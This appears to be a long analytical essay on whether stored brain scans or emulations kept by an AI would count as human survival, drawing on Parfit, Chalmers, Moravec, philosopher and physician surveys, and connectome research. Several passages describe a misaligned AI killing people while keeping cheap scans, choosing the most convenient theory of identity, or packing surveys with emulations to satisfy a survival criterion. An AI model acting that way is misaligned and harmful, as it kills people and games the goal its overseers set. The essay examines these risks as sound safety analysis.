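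If Parfit is right, an AI ordered to keep the same people alive could not always find out whether it had done so, however much it knew. Somebody would have to choose a cut-off, and an AI minimising costs would preserve only enough of each person to meet it. Under Parfit's threshold, psychological continuity would hold if half of a person's beliefs, memories and intentions carried over from each day to the next, even though less than a thousandth of the original ones would remain after ten days. Parfit considers direct connectedness more important than continuity, so he would not regard this as a good way to survive, but an AI that applied only the Psychological Criterion, in its widest version, would count it as survival.

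### Two copies of one person

In the second half of Parfit's story, which he calls the Branch-Line Case, the traveller presses the button and nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that a new scanner records people without destroying them, and that anyone who waits an hour can talk to themselves on Mars. But the scanner has damaged the traveller's heart, and the traveller will die within a few days. The traveller later talks over a video link to the replica, who promises to love the traveller's wife, care for the children and finish the traveller's book. Parfit admits that this is only a little consoling.

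The case leads to an argument against survival by copying. Let *O* be the person who pressed the button, *A* the person left on Earth and *B* the replica on Mars.

1. If *A* is *O* and *B* is *O*, then *A* is *B*.
2. *A* is not *B*, because *B* feels nothing when *A* is pinched, and will go on living for decades after *A* dies.
3. So *A* and *B* cannot both be *O*.

The replicator made *B* the same way it made the replica on every earlier trip. Copying alone therefore does not make someone the original, and if an earlier replica was the traveller, something besides the copying must have made it so.

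Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, argues that selves cannot be duplicated, because nobody could be in France and China at once, or both alive and dead. Since a program can be duplicated, Torres concludes that nobody could upload themselves. Torres also quotes the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls uploading a "very technologically sophisticated (and likely very, very expensive) form of suicide".

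The argument shows that two copies cannot both be the original, but not that a single copy would fail to be the original if no other existed. Chalmers makes the missing step explicit by imagining that someone uploads the brain of a man called Dave without destroying it. This leaves BioDave, who has the old body, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer. It is natural to say that BioDave is Dave and has the right to Dave's house and friends, and that DigiDave is not Dave. The pessimist then adds that if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave lives, he would not be Dave if the scan had killed BioDave either.

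Closest-continuer theories, of which Robert Nozick's is the best known, reject that last step. On these theories, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, provided the relation is close enough. BioDave is the closest continuer while he exists, but if the scan destroys him, DigiDave becomes the closest continuer. The usual objection is that whether I survive should depend on what happens to me, not on whether somebody else exists.

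This theory would be dangerous as a rule for an AI. If the AI held scans of living people, emulations run from those scans would not count as those people while they were alive. If the AI then killed the people, the emulations could become their closest continuers and count as the same people. The criterion would therefore do nothing to discourage the killing.

Another reply treats the scan as fission, like an operation that puts the two halves of someone's brain into separate bodies. On this view, Dave is identical to neither DigiDave nor BioDave, but he is related to both in the way that matters. Parfit (1987) accepts this and writes that someone in the Branch-Line Case should regard their prospect as "about as good as ordinary survival". Chalmers considers fission the best reply for an optimist about uploading, though he notes that it leaves the awkward question of whether DigiDave has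 the same rights as BioDave.

David Lewis described fission in a way that preserves identity. As Parfit explains it, Lewis held that two people were there all along, sharing one body until the division, much as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. This is consistent, but it makes a headcount depend on later copying. An AI could increase the number of people who had been alive in 2030 by running more copies of them in 2040.

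Parfit does not discuss uploading, and most of these theories are older than the idea of an AI keeping scans, so we have to infer their implications for uploads and scans from how they treat other cases. In the table, we assume that a running emulation would be conscious.

| Theory | Stored scan that nobody runs | Emulation started after death | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern identity | Not finally dead, but no process is running | Survives as they were when scanned | Survives |
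| Psychological continuity with any reliable cause | Nobody exists who could be the same person | Survives if there is only one emulation | Survives |
| Parfit's relation R | Nothing that matters continues unless someone runs the scan | About as good as survival, even with several emulations | About as good as survival |
| Closest continuer | No living continuer | Survives if nothing closer exists | Probably survives |
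| Animalism | Dead | Dead | Dies during the process |

The theories disagree most about emulations. None of them says that a person with only a stored scan is living now.

### Chalmers on three kinds of uploading

Chalmers separates destructive, gradual and non-destructive uploading because the arguments differ for each. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, slice it layer by layer, and load a model of its neurons into a computer. In gradual uploading, tiny devices each learn to imitate one neuron and then replace it. Non-destructive uploading would need a brain scanner far more precise than any that exists, or devices that copied the neurons without replacing them.

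Whether a person survives uploading depends first on whether the upload would be conscious. If consciousness requires biology, as some theorists believe, no one survives uploading in any sense that matters. Chalmers thinks consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. He argues for this with gradual uploading, in which artificial neurons replace a person's own one at a time, each doing exactly what the old one did. The person behaves as before and still says that they are conscious. It is hard to believe that replacing a single neuron could end their consciousness, and if it faded gradually, they would lose whole areas of experience without noticing. Chalmers concludes that consciousness most plausibly remains throughout. The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant in a neuron, and he allows that this might be false.

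Chalmers then asks whether Dave survives if someone replaces 1% of his brain each month for 100 months. Replacing 1% doesn't seem enough to turn Dave into somebody else, and if he is the same person after every step, he is the same person at the end. A critic can answer that small changes add up, as they do when a heap loses one grain of sand at a time. Chalmers accepts that they might, but asks why we should then think that we survive the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains. He is even more optimistic that Dave survives if he stays awake, because a single stream of consciousness would run from the old brain to the new one.

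Chalmers then speeds the process up from months to hours, then to minutes and seconds. If Dave survives all of these, it is hard to see why he would not survive instant replacement, which is destructive uploading. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that survival depends on the intermediate stages. A ship remains the same ship if shipwrights replace its planks one by one, but a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship.

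Chalmers leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but says he would hesitate before undergoing it. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is survival and certain that it is the safest method. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, only slightly more philosophers regarded teletransportation as survival than as death. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues that uploading poses no harder problem of identity than the cases of bodily transfer that philosophers already discuss.

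Chalmers's strongest case for survival does not apply to the scans in *AI 2027*. It depends on a brain that keeps working while each new part replaces an old one, but the robots in the story scan people who are already dead. An AI that wanted to save power would also have little reason to replace brains gradually, because that method needs hardware that runs every replaced part continuously from the first step. The philosophical case for survival is weakest for stored scans, which use little power.

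### A backup that nobody has restored

Even if the optimists are right that an emulation run from a scan would be the person who died, an archive of scans would not be a population of living people. If the scans are restorable backups, someone could restore the people in them, but the archive's owner decides whether that happens. Whatever the owner intends, nobody in the archive is living now, because living would require some process to be running.

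Moravec defines a person as a pattern and a process, and a stored tape preserves only the pattern. Although his line "you are not dead until the last copy is erased" sounds as though a file were enough, he explains that backups are for someone to read into a blank computer, which results in "another you". The tape is therefore useful because the process can be run again, which even a pattern theorist needs.

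Moravec also describes a transmitter that takes a person apart and sends the information to a receiver that is switched off. He writes that "the original person will be dead", and raises the case as a challenge to his own view. A pattern theorist could answer that the person might still be recovered if someone caught the signal. But if nobody ever does, the person never has another thought, and the signal makes no difference to them. The same is true of an archive that its owner never opens.

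An obvious objection is that people under anaesthetic are alive although they aren't thinking. Chalmers compares reviving a preserved brain to waking someone from a long coma, and would extend the comparison to uploads if optimism about uploading is correct. But an anaesthetised patient still has a living body. A better comparison is Parfit's gold watch, which spends a month in pieces on a repairer's shelf. Some would say the watch existed throughout, and others that it stopped existing and came back. Either way, it didn't tell the time that month, and if the repairer had never reassembled it, its owner would have had only the parts.

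Moravec speculates further, without committing himself, that if a complete description of a person already implies everything they would go on to experience, those experiences might exist even if nobody runs it. This would make the archive unnecessary too, because the description exists as a mathematical possibility whether or not anyone has written it down. Humanity would then survive whatever the AI did, so the survival criterion would not rule out any action.

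An AI could behave differently under each of the three conditions. If its criterion requires only that people *could* be restored, it can seal the archive and never open it. If the criterion requires that people *will* be restored, the AI needs a plan to revive them, but without a deadline it can postpone the plan every year and never clearly fail. If the criterion requires that people be living now, a dormant archive doesn't meet it, though a running emulation may still do so.

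The age of a backup matters too. Moravec points out that a tape preserves the person as they were when it was made, so if they die in an accident the next day, that day of their life is lost. He says that killing one of two active copies after they have lived separately for a year would be the murder of "a unique human being". By the same reasoning, even on the theory most favourable to copies, an AI that kills people and keeps scans from ten years earlier has destroyed people who are no longer the same as their scans.

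A capable AI also might not want to restore everybody. Chalmers considers reconstructive uploading, in which a superintelligence rebuilds a person from brain images, video, writings and the memories of others. He says it is unclear whether our successors would want to reconstruct everyone they had records of. His own strategy is to write about AI and uploading, in the hope that our successors will reconstruct him "if only to prove me wrong". The billions of people who have given a future AI no such reason would depend entirely on its goodwill.

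### Copies that are sold, delayed or altered

Replying to Greenblatt about selling human brain-states to aliens, Soares asked what would happen if the AI sold several copies of the same person, if a copy started running in an alien zoo only billions of years later, or if the aliens distorted the mind before restoring it. He said that the ordinary concept of death "gets dodgy" in such cases, but treated this as a tangent. Theories of identity give some answers, though not all of them are reassuring.

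If the AI made several sales, each buyer might run a copy. Under the Psychological Criterion, which excludes branching, none of the copies would be the original. Closest-continuer theories usually give the same answer when two continuers are equally close. A human revived by the first buyer might therefore count as the original only as long as the AI made no second sale, and it seems absurd for a person's survival to depend on that. Parfit would say that the original person has what matters in each copy, however many there are. This may be comforting if the buyers are kind, but if one is cruel, the person has as much reason to fear that copy's future as to look forward to the others'.

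Under a psychological theory of identity, a delay of billions of years matters little, because the copy has the same memories whenever it is started. But the delay matters a great deal if the survival criterion requires members of humanity to exist at every future time. That criterion fails once the last living human dies and only stored copies remain, even if someone is revived much later. The revived person would also have lost everyone they knew, unless the buyer had bought copies of those people too.

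If the aliens distort a mind before restoring it, the result lies somewhere on Parfit's range between a person and Greta Garbo. Removing one painful memory would leave most of the psychological connections in place, but rewriting the person's loyalties so that they enjoyed the zoo might not. In the middle of the range, Parfit would say that there is no answer to whether the person survived. He does not think this is a serious loss, since we could still describe exactly which memories and desires remained. An AI's survival criterion, however, must return yes or no, so the AI cannot leave the question open.

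### If the copies are other people

Suppose that the emulations are conscious people, but not the people who died. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, offers a way to work out what has been lost by distinguishing Going Extinct, the process in which people die out, from Being Extinct, the state of affairs afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that suffering and involuntary early death are bad, but people disagree about whether the absence of humans afterwards makes extinction worse.

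On equivalence views, which Torres broadly shares, extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. If an AI kills more than eight billion people, simulating new people afterwards does nothing for the dead and makes the catastrophe no less bad. A painless scan would remove the suffering but not the early deaths. An equivalence theorist could find nothing wrong with such a scan only by agreeing with Epicurus that death does not harm the person who dies.

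Further-loss views hold that Being Extinct is also bad, because it ends things of value. Torres cites Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another 10 million years, and another estimate of 10⁵⁸ digital people in the reachable universe. Emulations with good lives could supply that future for someone who wants as much happiness as possible. They could also continue unfinished science, and they might remember the dead, whose memory Günther Anders feared would vanish in a "second death". Whether other losses occur depends more on how the emulations live. Samuel Scheffler mentions singing, dancing, jokes and family celebrations, none of which would survive in a population that an AI used only for research.

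On a further-loss view, copies might make up for the lost future, though they would not undo the deaths. Some who hold such a view might consider that a good exchange. Torres quotes Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage, who wrote that billions of painful deaths would be "by far, not the worst thing about human extinction", because the absence of future generations would be worse. An AI with those priorities could kill everyone now alive if it expected its emulations to have more and better lives. The same reasoning would not justify killing everyone and keeping only a dormant archive, because nobody in the archive would be living a life.

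Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without humans, although most of them oppose killing anyone to bring this about. They would condemn the AI for the deaths, as the others do, but would probably prefer it to leave the scans off.

Torres also warns that people who agree on preventing human extinction may mean different things by "human". Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include non-biological descendants with at least comparable moral status. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres accuses those who use broad definitions of concealing support for the end of our species. This accusation is too general, because someone can count a successor as human and still think it wrong to kill the people it replaces. But a broad definition would be a poor survival criterion. If an AI built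 on Earth counts as life, it satisfies Bostrom's definition by itself, so it could report that humanity had survived even if it had kept no scans.

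## Surveys: what philosophers, scientists and the public count as survival

Theories of personal identity conflict on whether emulation counts as survival, and surveys show how many people hold each view. The best evidence on philosophers comes from PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. In October and November 2020, Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, invited 7,685 academic philosophers to answer multiple-choice questions, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Two of the questions concern copies. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives their full wording as "Teletransporter (new matter): death or survival?" and "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?"

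| Question | Number who answered | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter | 1,576 | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading | 1,017 | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

The percentages include philosophers who only leaned towards an answer and leave out those who skipped the question or didn't know the issue well enough. Philosophers who regard uploading as death outnumber those who regard it as survival by about two to one.

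Everyone received the teletransporter question, but only a random sixth of respondents had to answer the one on uploading, and the rest could choose to. Those who volunteered might have unusual views, but the results hardly changed when Bourget and Chalmers looked only at those who had to answer.

Fewer philosophers count uploading as survival than teletransportation, probably partly because the replica on Mars has a living brain and an emulation does not. Only 39.2% of philosophers thought that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 26.8% rejected the idea. The blog post *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021) notes that philosophers who thought people survive teletransportation tended to say the same about uploading. Both views also correlated weakly with expecting conscious AI.

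A philosopher's preferred theory of identity is a poor guide to what they think of copies. The psychological view was the most popular, with 705 supporters (43.7%), but only 555 philosophers said that people survive the teletransporter, so at least 150 supporters of the psychological view did not say this. An AI that inferred people's views on copies from their preferred theory would overestimate how many accept them.

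The questions are also very short. When PhilPapers first asked about the teletransporter in 2009, the physicist Sean Carroll pointed out that "new matter" was all the detail respondents got (Carroll 2009, *Who Are You?*). The uploading question does not specify whether the replacement is gradual, which Chalmers thinks matters a good deal, or whether there is more than one copy. Neither question covers a stored scan that nobody runs, so the survey provides no evidence that any philosopher would count an archive as survival.

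In 2009, 36.1% answered "survival" and 31.1% "death". Among comparable departments, support for either answer shifted by no more than about 3 percentage points between that survey and the later one. Bourget and Chalmers warn against comparing the overall results, which suggest a turn against the teletransporter, because the later survey covered many more departments and treated skipped questions differently.

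Some philosophers might object to a simulated life even if they believed they would survive in it. In the same survey, 76.9% of respondents said they would not enter the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experiences they like while cutting them off from the real world. An AI could preserve someone as an emulation in a pleasant simulation and still give them a life they would have refused.

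### Neuroscientists and doctors on preserved brains

Advocates of brain preservation often cite two figures from surveys of experts: a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain keeps its long-term memories, and a 25% chance that a patient preserved this way could ever be revived.

The 40% comes from *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), a survey of 312 neuroscientists conducted between August and October 2024. The survey went to 273 working addresses of researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory, and 33 replied (12.1%). It also went to 3,830 people whose addresses appeared in the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference, and 279 replied (7.3%). About a quarter of respondents did not finish.

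Respondents considered an animal's brain that scientists had chemically fixed and cooled under ideal conditions. Their median estimate was 41% that such a brain would keep enough information to decode "at least some long-term memories". They gave a median estimate of 40% that the preserved brain could in theory yield an emulation that accurately reproduced the original's long-term memory behaviour. That median rose to 62% if scientists had also recorded the animal's brain activity while it was alive. The 40% estimate would apply to the scans in *AI 2027*, unless the AI had recorded its victims' brain activity before killing them.

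The median was about 40%, but respondents disagreed widely. Their answers on decoding memories formed two clusters, one near 10% and the other near 75%. The memory researchers had a median of 30%, compared with 50% for the conference group, but there were too few memory researchers for the difference to be statistically significant.

The survey did not ask whether an emulation would be conscious or would be the same person. A forum post about the results, *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial*, nevertheless concludes that preservation has a substantial probability of being "good enough to preserve identity". That conclusion depends on the premise that a person survives if their memories do, which many philosophers reject.

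The 25% comes from *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026), which surveyed American doctors in October 2025 through Sermo, an online platform for healthcare professionals. Sermo also shows surveys to members who log in, so there is no response rate in the usual sense. Of the 382 doctors who started the main questions, 334 (87%) gave usable answers.

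The doctors considered a hypothetical elderly patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with the brain's structure intact down to its synapses. They estimated the probability that enough information for memory and personality remained "such that it may be technologically possible to revive this patient". The median estimate was 25.5%, and medians by specialty were between about 20% and 30%. Asked more generally whether preservation could lead to some form of revival, 27.9% of the doctors found this plausible and 47% implausible.

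In a summary for general readers, *According to doctors how feasible is preserving the dying*, Zeleznikow-Johnston shortens the question to how likely it was that the patient "could eventually be revived". This is close to the original, but it is easy to misread as a forecast of whether anyone would revive the patient. The doctors were judging only whether the brain would be a restorable backup. A few of them questioned whether a revived patient would be the same person. Of 1,487 written comments, 23 raised problems of consciousness or identity, but this count is rough because a language model helped sort the comments.

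The doctors also considered a terminally ill patient who had chosen assisted dying and asked for preservation. Support for making the procedure legal was 68% if it began after death, but fell to 44.3%, with 28.8% opposed, if it began once the patient was unconscious from the lethal drug but before the heart stopped. Doctors who thought preservation kept the patient alive would have little reason to wait for the heart to stop, since waiting damages the brain, though legal caution may explain part of the fall. This patient was dying and had asked for the procedure, unlike the healthy people an AI might scan.

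All three researchers work on brain preservation or have connections to it. Kendziorra belongs to the European Biostasis Foundation, and Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons are weirdly optimistic about cryonics for life extension survey finds* reports that Zeleznikow-Johnston advises the Brain Preservation Foundation. These ties make it important how the surveys recruited respondents, though they don't make the figures wrong. The invitation to neuroscientists mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, but the invitation to doctors named preservation in its title, so it may have attracted doctors already interested in the idea.

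### Public attitudes

Most surveys of the public ask about cryopreservation, in which a company freezes people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users’ sentiments towards cryopreservation* (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021) found that 20% of 1,487 respondents were interested in signing up and 6% had decided to be cryopreserved. These answers seem to overstate how many people will sign up, since only about 3,100 people in the United States have made arrangements.

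*Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* (Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 249 adults in Switzerland and found that 20.1% were interested in cryopreservation or had already signed up. While 86.7% agreed that it should be a personal choice if professionals carried it out to a high standard, only 15.7% thought it had a good chance of working. Most respondents would therefore let other people try cryopreservation without thinking it likely to work, so an AI would be wrong to treat their tolerance as a belief that cryopreserved people survive.

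In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, which was aimed at people interested in cryonics, 43% of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about the person they were now. The survey's write-up calls this baffling. The figure is high, but it is less than half even in this group.

Psychologists have studied moral attitudes to mind uploading more than beliefs about whether people survive it. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), Laakasuo and colleagues examined how sexual disgust, concern for purity and familiarity with science fiction affect these attitudes. In *The dark path to eternal life* (2021), they found that Machiavellian people, who are more willing to manipulate others, were more likely to approve. Other research links religiosity with disapproval and fear of death with approval.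 But someone could think uploading kills the person and still approve of it because adults should be free to take the risk.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied how the public in Britain and the United States judges human extinction. People wanted to prevent it, but most did not think it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors, apparently because they focused on the immediate deaths. More people judged extinction uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. If most people object mainly to the deaths, a flourishing population of new digital people would do little to reassure them.

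No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked directly whether digital people would count as humanity. Torres and other recent writers on the question argue about how to define "human" but do not measure what the public thinks the word covers.

### Would people say that the AI had killed everyone?

MIRI wants to persuade governments to halt frontier AI development, and its staff often say that misaligned AI will kill everyone. In a discussion of MIRI's 2024 communications strategy, a critic argued that reasonable people will ask whether it really would, so MIRI should be ready to defend the claim. Another commenter replied that if an AI kept some humans as brain scans and perhaps mistreated them, most reasonable people would treat this as "everyone will be killed (or worse)" and regard the distinction as nitpicking. A survey could test this claim about ordinary usage.

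Others objected that Greenblatt, whose arguments had prompted the exchange, was mostly describing a different outcome, in which living humans receive a solar system or two and have decent lives. One of them expected the average person to be much more alarmed by brain states on a hard drive than by a violent AI coup whose survivors went on living normally on Earth.

These two commenters disagree about whether MIRI's claim is fair, but neither expects ordinary people to think that somebody stored on a hard drive has survived. Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, also distinguishes being stored from being alive. He writes that he and his colleagues would not be comfortable saying that AI will kill everyone if they thought it likely to leave a few humans biologically alive, "as opposed to information-theoretically revivable". Greenblatt uses a more flexible test, whether the person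 would accept being uploaded.

No survey appears to have tested the claim. The PhilPapers question on uploading comes closest, but it went to philosophers and concerned an emulation, not a stored scan. In a proper test, members of the public would read about an AI takeover and say whether the AI had killed everyone and whether humanity was extinct. The details would also need to vary separately, because the original claim combines scanning with cruelty. People might agree with it because of the cruelty, which wouldn't show whether they count a scan as a survivor. Different respondents could read about dormant scans, contented emulations, or people who had volunteered.

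### An AI that picks the cheapest view

Surveys can show what people would accept as their own survival, but not whether an emulation is the same person or feels anything. People's views matter for any criterion meant to serve them, because an AI that uploads people who regard uploading as death has not given them what they wanted.

Opinion may matter more if Parfit is right that some questions about identity have no answer. The public can't be wrong about those questions, and the people whose lives depend on the cut-off for survival have the best claim to choose it, although each can reasonably choose only for themselves. A philosopher who would be happy to become an emulation can't consent for another who thinks the procedure would kill them.

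The split among philosophers is dangerous if the survival criterion lets an AI decide which view to use. If the criterion requires people to survive "on some reasonable view of identity", the AI can choose whichever view allows the substitute that uses the fewest resources, and it can easily call a view reasonable when more than a quarter of philosophers accept it. If people must instead survive on every reasonable view, the AI has to satisfy the strictest one, which rules out emulations.

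A majority rule would currently exclude uploading by a small margin and would not settle the teletransporter case, because neither answer reached 50%. A capable AI could also change the majority by persuading people, or by running many emulations and including them in the next survey. Emulations that remember being the original people would probably say that they had survived.

Disagreement can protect people if the AI has to weigh the views instead of choosing one. Let *v* be the resources that the AI would give up to be sure of one person's survival, and let *p* be the probability it assigns to a substitute being that same person. The extra value of keeping the person alive is then (1 − *p*)*v*. With *c*(*L*) and *c*(*A*) now standing for the cost per person, the AI keeps the living person if:

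*(1 − p)v > c(L) − c(A)*

If the AI adopts the view that copies are survivors, *p* is 1, the left-hand side is zero, and the loophole is open. If it sets *p* at 0.275, the share of philosophers who call uploading survival, living people keep 72.5% of *v*. That could be enough for the AI to spare them if doing so uses as few resources as Christiano and Greenblatt believe.

But the share of philosophers who hold a view is not the probability that the view is true, and an AI that is better at philosophy than they are may have no reason to use that share as its own probability. If it became convinced that copies are survivors, *p* would rise towards 1 and the protection would disappear, even if the people it was about to scan disagreed.

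## Laboratory evidence: what can be stored and restored today

Laboratories can already store genomes, preserve brains, map small pieces of brain tissue and train language models on people's words. They have restored only a bacterium, a few behaviours of a fruit fly, and imitations of how people answer questions.

### Genomes

In 2024, researchers at the University of Southampton used a laser to write a complete human genome into a small disc that resembles quartz. According to the university's *Human genome stored on ‘everlasting’ memory crystal* (2024), the largest such discs hold 360 terabytes for billions of years and withstand up to 1,000 °C. About 18,000 of them could hold everybody's genome. The team read each of the roughly three billion letters 150 times to check it. They put the disc in an archive in an Austrian salt cave and engraved it with a visual key, in case another species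 or a machine finds it. They hope it could serve as a blueprint for bringing humanity back from extinction.

The university concedes that nobody can yet make a human, or any other animal or plant, from genetic information alone. Its best precedent is the synthetic bacterium that Craig Venter's team created in 2010. Peter Kazansky, who leads the Southampton team, notes that scientists put this kind of synthetic genetic material into an existing cell. Growing a human from a genome would require an egg cell to express it and a womb to carry the embryo, and a finder who arrived long after the last human died would have neither. The finder would also have to recreate the chemical marks that control which genes are active in a cell (the genome's epigenetic state), because a DNA sequence doesn't record them.

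Fertility clinics regularly thaw frozen embryos that grow into healthy children. But a frozen embryo already consists of whole human cells, and a woman has to carry the pregnancy. An archive with embryos and a working artificial womb would be much closer to a backup of the species than a disc of genome sequences, though it could not bring back anyone who had died.

A genome file made from one identical twin would describe the other almost equally well, so it can't be a record of either in particular. A child grown from it would be more like a third twin, born much later. That child would learn to speak from whoever was there. If an AI raised the first generation, it would choose their language and what they knew about the people before them.

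### Preserved brains

Unlike a genome, a preserved brain might retain what a person learned. In 2015, Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy described aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, in which technicians pump a chemical fixative through the brain's blood vessels, add antifreeze, and cool the brain until it becomes a glassy solid. The fixative holds the brain's fine structure in place by bonding proteins together. It also stops all cell activity, and nobody knows how to reverse its effects. Warming the brain would therefore not revive the person. Someone would have to rebuild the brain, or scan it and run an emulation.

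Vitrification turns tissue to glass without forming ice. It can also be done without a fixative, which leaves open the possibility of reviving the tissue directly. Clinics store human eggs and embryos this way. A brain is far larger, so it is harder to fill with antifreeze and to cool and rewarm evenly, and nobody has revived a human brain from storage.

Evidence that a method preserves structure is not evidence that it preserves function. Researchers test structure by checking under a microscope whether they can still trace the neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons), but to test function they have to get neurons working again. A chemically fixed brain could pass the structural test perfectly and still have no chance of working again as tissue.

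There is good evidence that a brain's structure can be preserved. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, explain that researchers map a brain by fixing it chemically, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and imaging them. Every map made this way is evidence that fixation can keep the wiring intact.

Nobody has yet shown that a person's memories can be read from that wiring. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation, reports a $100,000 grand prize for the first true demonstration of decoding a non-trivial memory from static brain data, such as a connectome. Neuroscientists gave a median estimate of about 40% for the chance that a well-preserved brain keeps such memories, but no laboratory had demonstrated this when they gave it.

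### Maps of brains

Researchers have mapped whole brains only in small animals. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes the connectome of one adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. Software traced the neurons in electron microscope images, and scientists and volunteers corrected its mistakes.

The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses there, and Zanichelli and colleagues count about 120,000 of the cells as neurons. Before mapping the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse looked at images and videos. Few other datasets combine wiring and activity from the same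 animal.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map that shows synapses | Behaviour reproduced by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Whole nervous system, in about ten worms | Basic movements |
| Fruit fly | About 139,000 in the brain | Whole brain | Feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million in the brain | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | None |
| Human | About 86 billion in the brain | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | None |

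A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the human sample.

The gap is closing, though. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost $16,500 per neuron for the first worm mapped and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who led the project behind the report, recalls a 2023 estimate that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost at least $7 billion. He now thinks it would take about five years and $100 million, or less than $1.50 per neuron. Even at that price per neuron, mapping one human brain would cost more than $120 billion. Schons still finds it plausible that a human brain will run on a computer within a few decades.

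The images of one human brain would also take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. That is at least two million times the petabyte per person at which tape storage looks cheap. Even compressed 128-fold, the best result the report mentions, the images would fill more than 15,000 petabytes. A petabyte might be enough for the finished map, which only lists neurons and their connections. An AI trying to save resources would have a reason to keep the map and delete the images, which would also delete any detail in them that later turned out to matter.

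A wiring map leaves out much of what determines how a brain behaves. Electron microscopes show which neurons connect, but little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Recordings from the living brain can fill in some of this. But nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once while resolving individual spikes, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Dead tissue is easier to image because researchers can take their time. An AI that scanned its victims after killing them, as in *AI 2027*, would get their wiring but would have to infer how their neurons had behaved.

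The fly map also shows that a typical brain is an incomplete guide to a particular one. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that its cell counts and strong connections largely agreed with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain, so it is a good guide to fruit flies in general. However, the main neurons of the mushroom body, which flies need for learning and remembering smells, varied a great deal. Preserving an individual fly would require copying the mushroom body accurately, because it probably holds much of what the fly had learned.

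### Running models of a fly and a mouse

A connectome is only a stored copy. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the fly's connectome into a running model of 127,400 neurons. Each neuron's voltage drifts back to −52 millivolts without input. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, and this raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it connects to in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The researchers took nearly all their settings from earlier work and left only one free, the strength of a single synapse.

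The model has no body, so the researchers stimulated its taste neurons and watched a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the response depends on the fly's actual wiring.

Shiu and colleagues then activated 106 types of neuron in the model and used light to activate the same types in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make a fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but 4 of them did. Overall, 95% of these predictions were correct, and Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* later reported the same accuracy for the model. But most types had no effect on real flies, so predicting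 "no effect" every time would have been right 87% of the time. Across all 164 testable predictions, including some about grooming, 91% were correct. Excluding the 106 neuron tests, 84% were correct.

Some of the misses came from things the model leaves out. In living flies, a type of neuron called Usnea is important for feeding, but it had no role in the model. Follow-up experiments suggested that Usnea uses neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model doesn't include. The model also leaves out internal states such as hunger. A human emulation with similar gaps might be unable to feel hungry or respond to a hormone.

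None of these experiments tested whether the mapped fly had survived in the model. The researchers had to use other flies because the mapped fly was dead, and they tested responses that flies share, not anything the mapped fly had learned.

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, connected the model to a virtual body. In the company's video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom off virtual dust, and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the brain model controls the body through only a few outputs, whereas a real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals down from the brain. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The simulated visual system barely affects the fly's behaviour, and learning and hormonal changes are largely missing. Eon says its results do not prove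 that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

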